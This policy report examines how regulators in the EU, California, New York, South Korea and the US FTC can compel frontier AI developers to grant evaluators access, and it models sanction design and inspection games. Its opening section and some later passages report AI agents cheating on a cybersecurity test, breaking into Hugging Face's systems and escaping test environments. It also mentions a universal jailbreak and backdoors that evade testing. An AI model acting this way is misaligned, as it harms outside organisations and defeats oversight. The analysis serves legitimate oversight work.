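# Enforcing audits of AI training runs and demands for access to frontier AI developers

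## What is an access demand, and why would a developer refuse one?

An access demand is a request by a public authority, or by an appointed evaluator, to see a frontier developer's models, records, staff or premises. Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Most outsiders who have looked inside these companies were invited by the company, which set the terms. The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission a legal power to demand access, but access still usually depends on the company's consent. This becomes a problem when a company refuses, or agrees and then delays.

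Calls for access grew in 2026 after several incidents. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was running internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test (*OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Tom's Guide). Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models entered outside systems without authorisation (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). These events happened during the developers' own testing, where no customer or regulator was watching.

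### What there is to see in a training run

A training run is the computation that produces or improves a model, and it often lasts weeks or months. The developer first collects and filters data, mostly text and computer code. The model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. At each step, the computation passes a batch of data through the network, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. Thousands of specialised chips share this work. The amount of processing they do is the run's compute, which engineers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP.

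The software periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. If a chip fails or someone orders a halt, the run can resume from the last checkpoint and lose only the work done since. After the first long stage of training come shorter ones, in which the developer trains the model on chosen examples or rewards answers that score well (reinforcement learning), and tries to teach it to refuse dangerous requests. The company then offers the model to customers, usually behind filters that block some questions and answers. Developers guard the weights closely because anyone who obtains them can run the model without those filters.

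An outsider could look in before the run starts, when the developer settles the data and the plan. During the run, they could examine checkpoints, logs, code and chips, and afterwards the finished model and the developer's own test results. They could also look in while the company uses the new model internally before selling it, a stage that is easy to overlook. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during that stage.

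### Evaluation, audit and inspection

Three kinds of outside scrutiny go by similar names. An evaluation tests a model. Researchers typically give it questions or scenarios and analyse the responses to learn what the model can do or to find behaviour its makers did not want (NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). In June 2026, for example, the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks.

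An audit checks a developer's claims or conduct against a stated standard, and the auditor may never type a question into the model. METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the evidence did not adequately support the section's conclusion. One weakness was a survey of how staff used the model, which had too small a sample and questions too coarse to show much about overall risk. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in models, has taken on a similar task at OpenAI. According to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, it will assess four claims, the first being that training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers.

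An inspection is a visit with the power to look around, copy records and question people. Inspectors can look for evidence that the company did not choose to show them. A voluntary visit came close to this in the summer of 2026. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They had no legal power to stay longer or search the premises.

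Companies do not keep to these distinctions. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI defined third-party assessments as evaluations that confirm, or add evidence to, claims about safety. That definition covers both testing the model and checking on the company, so a reader who hears that outsiders "assessed" a model cannot tell which they did.

### Levels of access

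The shallowest level is querying the model through an interface. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. It could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published account.

The next kind of access is to internal documents. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied non-public information along with access to their most capable internal models. Access to source code goes further, because the code shows what the developer's systems do even if the documents describe them inaccurately. In November 2026, OpenAI listed source code, checkpoints and training data among the resources that its new outside assessors could receive,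 according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Evaluators with access to the weights rarely receive a copy. They can study a model's internal states while the weights stay on the developer's servers, as Goodfire, a company that specialises in reading those states, has agreed to do at OpenAI. Access can also cover the training infrastructure, meaning the machines and tools on which the work runs, and the developer's staff. Six METR staff now have company hardware, office space and internal systems at Anthropic, on roughly the same footing as its own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic's employees may talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague, except about a few closed subjects, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

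These levels of access are not strictly ordered. An evaluator who has the weights but cannot question an engineer may not know how the developer trained the model. An engineer can also tell an evaluator, in a single conversation, which of ten thousand documents is worth reading.

### How much access evaluators have had

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) gives the fullest account of past practice. It surveys public reports from developers and evaluators, along with existing standards, and divides access into three parts: contact with the model, information about it, and time.

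The time evaluators get with a model before release has ranged from none to more than 20 business days. Evaluators who get none test the commercial product, whose filters can hide the model's abilities and whose usage limits can keep samples too small for firm conclusions. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues argue that in three weeks or less, evaluators can find obvious weaknesses but usually cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones. But during a longer period, the developer may keep changing the model and release a different version from the one evaluators tested.

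Evaluators have usually had black-box access, meaning they send the model questions and read its answers, sometimes with the chain of thought. Grey-box access also shows them some of the model's internal information, such as the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word, and lets them train the model further on their own data. White-box access lets them see all of the model's internal states. No sample of questions can cover everything a user might type, and black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that only a particular input sets off. Evaluators with shallow access therefore tend to miss dangerous abilities that the model has.

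Evaluators have also received little information. In one case, OpenAI attested that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, and METR had to take the statement on trust. Charnock and colleagues propose three combined access levels to give the parties a common vocabulary.

| Level | Contact with the model | Information | Where it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model of low systemic risk |
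| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A release with a significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step-change in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

The levels are a proposal, and the survey could count only what companies and evaluators had made public. The survey dates from January 2026, before the promises made that autumn.

### What the companies have promised

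In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to admitting embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access close to that of an employee. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that they would verify safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess the training process as well as the finished model. He cited the precedent of bank supervision, in which regulators sometimes place supervisors alongside a bank's employees. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that such evaluators can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, called the idea good and said his company would adopt it too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes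 Three-Step Plan*. Anthropic admitted METR's team in October. OpenAI signed up four assessors in November, on terms that fall short of Altman's promise and let the company choose which staff some of the assessors may question.

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer NVIDIA. "Super intelligence" is his administration's preferred name for advanced AI. The accord has four layers. Each company is to run internal controls that monitor its models during training and deployment, and an internal team is to check that those controls work. An independent external auditor or evaluator is to assess the same controls. An independent committee of the board is to receive the reports and see that the company fixes the problems they reveal.

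The Accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", and Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It provides for no government-appointed auditor or common testing method (Kumari, *US AI accord*). The third layer, as quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, commits each company to "partner with" an outside assessor but sets no level of access and no consequence for refusal. The signatories said that it may make sense to write the measures into law over time. In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, listing embedded evaluators among five elements that legislation should contain.

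### Reasons to refuse, and reasons to ask

Companies most readily cite trade secrets as their reason for refusing. Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks. Reuters traced many of the disputes to the fact that information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to the risk. The details of a training method are an obvious example. Even modest access can reveal secrets, since evaluators can work out a model's size and architecture from the probabilities it returns. An evaluator who serves several developers may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

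Security is a related worry with higher stakes. Each additional person with deep access is another way the weights could leak, and evaluators often need a version of the model with its refusals removed, which a dishonest evaluator could misuse. Cost and delay are more ordinary concerns. Staff must supervise the visitors and build the safeguards, and 20 business days is about a month, during which a rival may release first.

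Charnock and colleagues think that companies can probably manage these problems with methods other industries already use: temporary accounts, on-site reading rooms, logs of who opened which file, and interfaces that keep the weights on the developer's servers. Such arrangements are called managed access, meaning inspection under rules that let inspectors check a fact while shielding unrelated secrets. Managed access addresses the fear of leaks fairly well but does much less about legal exposure, because an accurate finding can itself be used against the company. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". A company that expects such lawsuits has a motive to keep interviews short and written findings few, even if the inspector is trustworthy.

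Stalling serves all these motives and looks better than refusing. A developer can welcome evaluators in principle and then negotiate for weeks over confidentiality, scope and names. By the time the two sides agree, the stage of training the evaluators wanted to observe may be over.

The argument for demanding access is that developers otherwise assess their own models. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, it took six hours of expert effort to find a universal jailbreak, a general technique for getting around a model's restrictions. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version, so the public had only the company's word for it, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

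Better tests of finished models would not close this gap by themselves. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is difficult to ensure that test results apply much beyond the specific settings of the test. If that is right, some of the evidence about a model lies in how the company trained it and what staff noticed along the way, and outsiders can get that evidence only if the company cooperates or is compelled to provide it.

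### Three properties of a sanction

Compulsion requires a sanction, and three properties of sanctions matter here. They are separate, and a penalty can have one without the others.

A graduated sanction starts mild and increases in set steps while non-compliance continues. In many cities, for example, an unpaid parking fine goes up after a few weeks, and later the city clamps the car. One common tool is the periodic penalty payment, a fine that builds up for each day or week that a company disobeys an order.

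An automatic sanction takes effect when an event defined in the rules, called the trigger condition, occurs, unless someone acts to stop it. For example, a bank adds a late fee to a credit card bill without anyone deciding that the customer deserves one. Such rules often include a cure period, the time a developer has to comply before the sanction takes effect. Diplomats use a variant called snapback, in which suspended sanctions return unless a decision keeps them suspended.

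A reversible sanction ends once the developer complies, and its direct effects can be undone. For example, a library might block a borrower's card until the overdue book comes back. The credit card fee is automatic but irreversible, since the bank keeps the money after the customer pays. Rules for AI developers could add a reversal window, a set period after the sanction takes effect during which it is lifted in full if the developer grants access or wins a review.

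A sanction for refusing an inspection is different from a penalty for what the inspection finds. Under British drink-driving law, a driver who fails without reasonable excuse to give a breath sample commits an offence, even if sober. Driving over the limit is a separate offence. To prove a refusal, the authority only has to show that it made a lawful request and that the driver did not comply, whereas proving that a driver was over the limit depends on the evidence in the sample.

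The separation has a further use for AI developers. A developer that refuses access can still grant it later, so the sanction for refusing can end on the day it does. Granting access does not undo a dangerous training run or a false safety claim, so a penalty for either must rest on its own evidence and procedure. If a single penalty covered both the refusal and the underlying conduct, a developer with something to hide would gain nothing by granting access, and an innocent one could not be sure that doing so would end the sanction.

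## What can authorities do now when a developer refuses access?

The European Union has the strongest legal powers to demand access to a frontier model, but by early December 2026 it had used only the mildest of them. Laws in California, New York and South Korea mostly require companies to publish or report information, and their maximum fines are far lower than the EU's. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can demand documents and testimony from most companies, but has to go to court if a company ignores the demand. Public reports show no case in which any of these authorities has penalised a frontier developer for refusing access.

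### The European procedure

The EU's AI Act covers providers of general-purpose AI models, companies that offer models in the EU that can do many different tasks. It places heavier duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. These providers must test their models, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, supervises them. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to the law-firm bulletin WSGR Data Advisor, providers generally have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

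The AI Office prefers to start with dialogue. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

The first formal power is the information request. Under *Article 91* in the European Commission's edition of the Act, the Commission can ask a provider for the documentation that the Act obliges it to keep, and for anything else it needs to judge whether the provider is complying. The request must give its legal basis and purpose, list the information, set a deadline and warn of the fines for wrong, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office may choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider first. An information request can cover documents about a training run, but it does not give officials access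 to the provider's premises.

*Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself, after consulting a board of national representatives. It may do so when a company's answers to information requests are insufficient to assess compliance, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. A company can therefore postpone an evaluation on the first ground by answering information requests slowly, but not one on the second. The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the work and demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code.

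Under Article 93, the Commission can also require a provider to meet the Act's general duties, reduce a systemic risk that an evaluation has revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider offers commitments during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, compares this to EU competition law, where a company can end an investigation by promising to change its behaviour.

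The Commission can order a provider to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern, so a provider can prevent such an order by blocking the evaluation. The Commission can order a model's withdrawal without meeting that condition, as long as withdrawal is "necessary and appropriate". In principle, then, it could take a model off the European market because the provider would not let anyone examine it. Nobody has tested that reading, and a court would probably ask whether withdrawal was proportionate.

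### The fine for refusing

*Article 101* of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's edition, sets the maximum fine for denying access for an evaluation at 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to breaking the Act's rules, ignoring an information request or answering it falsely, and disobeying an order under Article 93. Christoph gives a lower maximum for denying access, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. That figure probably comes from Article 99, which Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains sets 1% or €7.5 million for misleading national authorities.

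European law therefore treats refusal as an offence in itself, much as British law does when a driver refuses to give a breath sample. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* quotes Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, calling a blocked evaluation "finable on its own". The Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, but a company that refuses after receiving a written decision with a deadline would struggle to argue that it did neither.

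The maximum fine is the same for refusing access as for other breaches. A provider that expects an evaluation to uncover a serious breach therefore risks no larger a fine by refusing, and refusing keeps the evidence from the Commission. The Commission must consider the gravity and duration of an infringement when setting the fine, so a longer refusal should bring a larger fine. But it imposes the fine only once, at the end of a procedure, and granting access afterwards does not cancel it.

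### Daily fines cover products but not models

A periodic penalty payment would suit a refusal better than a single fine, but no paragraph of Article 101 gives the Commission the power to impose one on a model's provider. Article 101 does refer to "the amount of the fine or periodic penalty payment", and the Commission's procedural regulation of July 2026 sets time limits for both. The reference in Article 101 is most likely left over from drafting. The procedural regulation cannot supply the power, because the Commission makes such regulations to implement an act of Parliament and Council and cannot use them to create new penalties. Unless a court decides otherwise, a provider that refuses access to a model faces a single fine and no daily one.

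Daily fines do exist elsewhere in the same Act. In July 2026 the EU amended it with a law called the Digital Omnibus, available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. The amendment put the AI Office in charge of AI systems built by the same company that made the underlying model, such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI builds on its own models. The AI Office can inspect these companies on site, and its officials may enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If someone obstructs an inspection, national authorities must help the officials, with the police if necessary.

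*Article 75c*, one of the new provisions, also lets the AI Office impose periodic penalty payments to make a company submit to an investigation or inspection, answer a formal information demand or carry out a corrective order. The cap is 5% of "average daily income or worldwide annual turnover" per day, a clumsy phrase that most sensibly means 5% of an average day's turnover. For a company with annual turnover of €20 billion, the cap would be about €2.7 million a day. The maximum single fine under Article 101 would be €600 million, and the daily payments would add up to that amount after 219 days.

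The Office therefore has stronger tools for inspecting a chatbot than for inspecting the model inside it. It could not easily use the chatbot tools to inspect the model, because it needs reasonable grounds to suspect that the system breaks the Act before it can open an investigation. The Digital Omnibus postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028. That leaves mainly the bans on certain practices and the transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine. A suspected breach of those duties would hardly justify a search for training logs.

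### What an access decision can demand

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August 2026, sets procedural rules that fill in much of what the Act leaves open. When the European Commission demands access to a model, its decision must specify the technical means, components, conditions and time limit. The decision may also set minimum speeds and volumes, so that a provider cannot claim to comply while offering a connection too slow to run the tests.

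The regulation lists these forms of access: APIs, internal access, source code, model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's internal state while using it. Access may extend to every level that the provider gives its own employees. A legal order would then match much of the access that METR's staff received at Anthropic by invitation. The list covers the model and the machines that host it, but not staff interviews or entry to offices, so the Commission would have to use written information requests to find out how a company ran its training.

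Providers also must not impose technical or other limits that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission may require them to switch off logs that record what its evaluators do. Otherwise, a provider could see which tests the evaluators ran and adjust the model to pass them.

The regulation also requires the Commission, before appointing an outside expert, to consider the expert's contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. This could complicate the appointment of METR and Apollo Research, which know frontier models well but have worked with the companies they would be examining. Past contracts do not automatically disqualify an expert. A provider may object to an appointment, but the regulation does not pause the deadline for access while the Commission considers the objection. A provider that wants more time must ask before the deadline expires and give substantiated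 reasons. The Commission then judges whether a delay would harm the investigation.

### From refusal to fine

If a provider misses the deadline, the Commission can open proceedings to fine it. The Commission must then send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply, which may run to 50 pages plus annexes. The provider also has a right to see the Commission's file, with protections for other companies' secrets. Once the Commission decides, the provider can challenge the decision in the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

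Apart from the 21-day minimum, the rules set no timetable. The nearest precedent is the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms. Christoph notes that the Commission opened cases against several platforms within months of that law's main duties taking effect, but fined none in the first year. Its case against X, opened in December 2023, led to a €120 million fine in December 2025. At that pace, a fine for blocking a model's evaluation would come long after the training run had ended, and possibly after the company had replaced the model.

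In an emergency, the regulation lets the Commission impose interim measures before it opens proceedings. The Commission may order a provider to act, or even keep a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It needs only a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the Act. Refusing access could count as the infringement, but the Commission would still need evidence of the danger, which the refusal may conceal. A provider might also argue in court that the Commission gave itself this power in a procedural regulation without a clear basis in the Act's articles on models.

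A developer is unlikely to avoid a fine by delaying. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, and for continuing conduct the period starts only when the conduct stops. An information request, an access request, an invitation to a structured dialogue or the opening of proceedings restarts the five-year period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time spent in court. Once a fine is final, the Commission has another five years to enforce it.

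### What the Commission has done since August

Until August, the Commission depended on developers' goodwill for access to their models. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had produced no access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. In June, Anthropic agreed to share Mythos, after the EU had sought it for months.

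The Commission used its new powers within a month, sending its first formal information requests on 29 August, according to Mondaq. One set asked developers of advanced models about safety, security, external evaluation and monitoring after release. A second went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in the informal dialogues. OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, according to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. The Commission is also building secure test environments to examine advanced models itself, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports.

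In the autumn, the Commission asked more specific questions about the incidents in which AI agents had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' systems. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, as saying in Lisbon in November that the companies had filed incident reports as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. If so, even an honest answer to an information request may leave out what a regulator needs, which strengthens the case for examining the systems directly.

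The Commission has yet to face an outright refusal from OpenAI or Anthropic. Both sent their replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing them, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. It had ordered no model evaluation and imposed no fine under these powers. It plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*.

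A developer could refuse access on the ground that the EU AI Act exempts research and testing that take place before a model reaches the market. Some lawyers argue that the Act therefore does not cover models still under test. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official reads the exemption more narrowly, saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during the test phase, but that they do apply if a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. KultureGeek points to another argument for the Commission, that Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess risks that arise from developing them.

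If the lawyers are right, the Commission can demand to see a finished product but not the training or internal use that came before it. A company could then refuse access to an unreleased model on the ground that the Commission had no right to demand it. Even on the official's reading, the Commission could demand access only after something had gone wrong.

Staffing may limit authorities more than the law does. A legal team can fine a company for refusing access, but using that access takes engineers. Christoph, writing in May 2026, described the unit that oversees systemic-risk models as small and the pool of independent evaluators as even smaller. He cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Digital Omnibus requires the AI Office to have adequate resources, subject to the EU's budget procedure, but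 also gives it the new job of supervising AI systems.

### California, New York and South Korea

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and regularly send that office summaries of the risks they see in using their models internally. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as trusting companies to devise their own safety practices while giving public bodies the means to verify their claims.

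Authorities have few means of verification under SB 53, which gives no official the power to test a model, read source code or enter a building. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, by suing for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Refusing an evaluator access is not in itself a violation.

SB 53 offers one indirect route, because it also penalises a large developer that fails to follow its own published framework, which must describe how the company uses third parties to assess risks. A company that firmly promised evaluator access in its framework could face a penalty for breaking that promise. But it could also rewrite the framework, as long as it published the change and a justification within 30 days. The promises of embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI made in the autumn would be easier to enforce in California if both companies put them in their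 frameworks.

New York's RAISE Act follows the same model, with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting safety incidents. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The governor's amendments cut these maximums from the $10 million and $30 million the legislature had passed. The act, which does not take effect until 1 January 2027, creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Singer and colleagues note that SB 53 has also inspired a similar framework in Illinois.

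South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, by contrast combines broad investigative powers with weak penalties. When the Ministry of Science and ICT suspects a breach or receives a complaint, it can demand materials, send officials into a company's offices and examine its records. It can then order the company to stop or correct the breach. But the maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), a small sum for a frontier developer, and it applies only to a short list of offences. Disobeying a corrective order is on that list, but refusing the investigation is not. The ministry also announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose any fines.

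### The FTC and the courts

No US federal statute gives an agency a power like the one in Article 92, although several bills are before Congress. In 2026 the FTC used its general consumer-protection powers instead. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

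The FTC can demand information from a developer under its authority over unfair or deceptive business practices. For example, it can investigate whether a company's public statements about safety were true, and require documents, written answers and sworn testimony. It cannot use these demands to put an evaluator inside a company or to test a model.

In consumer-protection cases, the FTC's formal tool is the civil investigative demand, which works like a subpoena. A company that objects can ask the FTC to narrow or cancel the demand, normally within 20 days. If the company loses or ignores the demand, the FTC must ask a federal district court to enforce it. Under the Supreme Court's test from *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), which agencies usually pass, the judge asks whether the inquiry is within the agency's authority, whether the demand is definite enough and whether the information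 is reasonably relevant.

The company risks a penalty only if it then disobeys the court. The judge can hold it in contempt and impose a fine that grows each day until it complies, which is a strong incentive. But reaching that point can take years if the company has real arguments. The FTC subpoenaed the drug maker Boehringer Ingelheim in 2009, and in 2018 a federal appeals court was still ruling on whether attorney-client privilege protected some of the documents.

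The FTC can order companies to file special reports, as it did in September 2025 when it asked OpenAI, Meta, xAI and four other companies about companion chatbots. Under an older provision of the FTC Act, a company that has not filed 30 days after a notice of default owes a fixed penalty for each further day, with no court order needed. The penalty was originally $100 a day, and inflation adjustments have raised it to several hundred dollars. The government still has to sue to collect it, and the amount is negligible for a frontier developer.

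### The powers side by side

| Power | Who holds it | Penalty for refusal | Time from demand to penalty | Used by early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU information request (Article 91) | European Commission, through the AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No fixed limit; the deadline in the request, then at least 21 days to answer findings | Yes, since August 2026 |
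| EU model evaluation (Article 92) | European Commission, through the AI Office | Same | Same | No |
| EU order to restrict or withdraw a model (Article 93) | European Commission | Same, for disobeying the order | Same; interim measures can come sooner | No |
| EU inspection of AI systems (Articles 75a and 75c) | AI Office | Fines, plus up to 5% of average daily turnover per day | Daily payments run from a date set in the decision | No reported use |
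| SB 53 reporting duties | California attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation; no power to demand a model | Length of a lawsuit | Reporting duties in force; no power over access to use |
| RAISE Act reporting duties | New York attorney general | Up to $1 million, then $3 million; no power to demand a model | Length of a lawsuit | No; takes effect in January 2027 |
| AI Basic Act investigation | South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT | None for refusal itself; up to 30 million won for disobeying a corrective order | Grace period of at least a year from January 2026 | No reported use against a frontier developer |
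| FTC investigative demand | FTC, with a federal court to enforce it | None until a court orders compliance, then contempt | Months, or years if the company contests it | Yes, against Anthropic and OpenAI; no reported court enforcement |

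## How large must a penalty be, and how should it rise?

A company that considers only money will refuse inspectors whenever refusing costs less than admitting them. The cost of admitting them includes any fine the inspection leads to, so legislators have to set the penalty for refusal with that fine in mind. In the AI Act, European legislators set the same maximum fine for refusing an inspection as for the violations it might uncover. In competition law, they set the maximum fine for obstructing an inspection at a tenth of the maximum for the offence under investigation.

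### The developer's choice

Suppose a developer receives a lawful access demand. Admitting the inspectors costs it an amount c, which covers staff time, secure rooms and delay. There is a chance q that the inspectors find a breach, for which the authority will fine the company an amount F. Refusing costs a penalty R. The company admits the inspectors if

c + qF < R

If a company has an annual turnover of $50 billion and both fines are set at the AI Act's maximum of 3% of turnover, F and R are each $1.5 billion. If admission costs $50 million and inspectors have a one in five chance of finding a breach, admission costs the company an average of $50 million plus a fifth of $1.5 billion, or $350 million. Refusal costs $1.5 billion, so the company lets the inspectors in.

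If R were only $1 million, California's maximum civil penalty, the same company would refuse even if it had broken no rule, because admission alone costs fifty times as much as the penalty.

Equal maximums also fail when a company is almost sure that inspectors will catch it, and that is the company the authority most needs to inspect. Admission costs the company $50 million plus q times the $1.5 billion penalty, so refusal is cheaper once q exceeds about 0.97. To get inspectors into such a company, the law has to set R above F by more than the $50 million cost of admission, which here means above $1.55 billion, or let the penalty for refusal keep growing until the company gives in.

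These figures apply only if the authority is certain to impose the maximum. A company that doubts this will multiply R by the chance that it has to pay. In the example, refusal is cheaper if the company puts that chance below 23%. A company that refuses may still be caught, since a former employee may reveal the breach. If the authority has a one-in-ten chance of proving the breach without an inspection, refusal costs another $150 million on average.

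The figure for c is the easiest to dispute. If a leaked training method could cost the company $2 billion, even an innocent developer would rather pay $1.5 billion than take a serious risk of a leak. Rules that protect secrets during an inspection therefore reduce the penalty the authority needs.

A daily penalty changes the calculation because the total keeps growing until the company complies. At the EU's cap of 5% of average daily turnover, which covers AI systems but not models, the company in the example would owe about $6.85 million a day. If it held out for 100 days, it would pay $685 million and still have to let the inspectors in. Holding out makes sense only if the company expects the authority to give up, or the evidence to disappear, before the penalties exceed the cost of letting inspectors in. That would take 51 days if inspection carried a one-in-five chance of a fine, and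 226 days, longer than many training runs, if the company were certain to receive the maximum fine.

### How often inspectors need to come

A company decides whether to break a rule before any inspector arrives, based partly on how likely an inspection is. Game theorists have studied this problem since the 1960s, when it arose in arms control. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys the field, which now extends to auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance.

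An inspection game is played between an inspector with limited resources and a company that would profit from breaking a rule if nobody looked. The company breaks the rule if it knows that no inspector will come and complies if it knows that one will, but when it complies, the inspector could have saved the effort. Neither player can settle on a fixed plan without giving the other a reason to change, so the inspector does best to inspect unpredictably, with a certain probability, p.

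Let b be the company's gain from an undetected breach. With probability 1 − p nobody comes and the company keeps b. With probability p an inspector comes, the company loses the gain and pays F. A breach is a bad bet when pF is larger than (1 − p)b, which rearranges to

p > b / (b + F)

If a breach gains a developer $300 million and the fine is $1.5 billion, the threshold is 300/1,800, or one in six. An authority could deter the breach by inspecting slightly more than one in six large training runs, chosen at random. If the fine were only $150 million, it would have to inspect more than two in three. Large fines can therefore substitute for inspectors, and authorities find it harder to hire inspectors than to write large fines into law.

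It also matters whether the inspector commits to a rate in advance. An inspector who decides case by case will skip inspections that don't seem worthwhile, and companies will learn to breach the rules just rarely enough that inspections still don't seem worthwhile. Avenhaus and colleagues show that the inspector can instead act as a "leader", announcing a strategy and being bound by it. If an authority commits to inspecting slightly more than one run in six, the company's best response is to comply every time. The authority then has to keep carrying out inspections that it expects to find nothing, which is difficult to defend in a budget hearing unless the law requires them.

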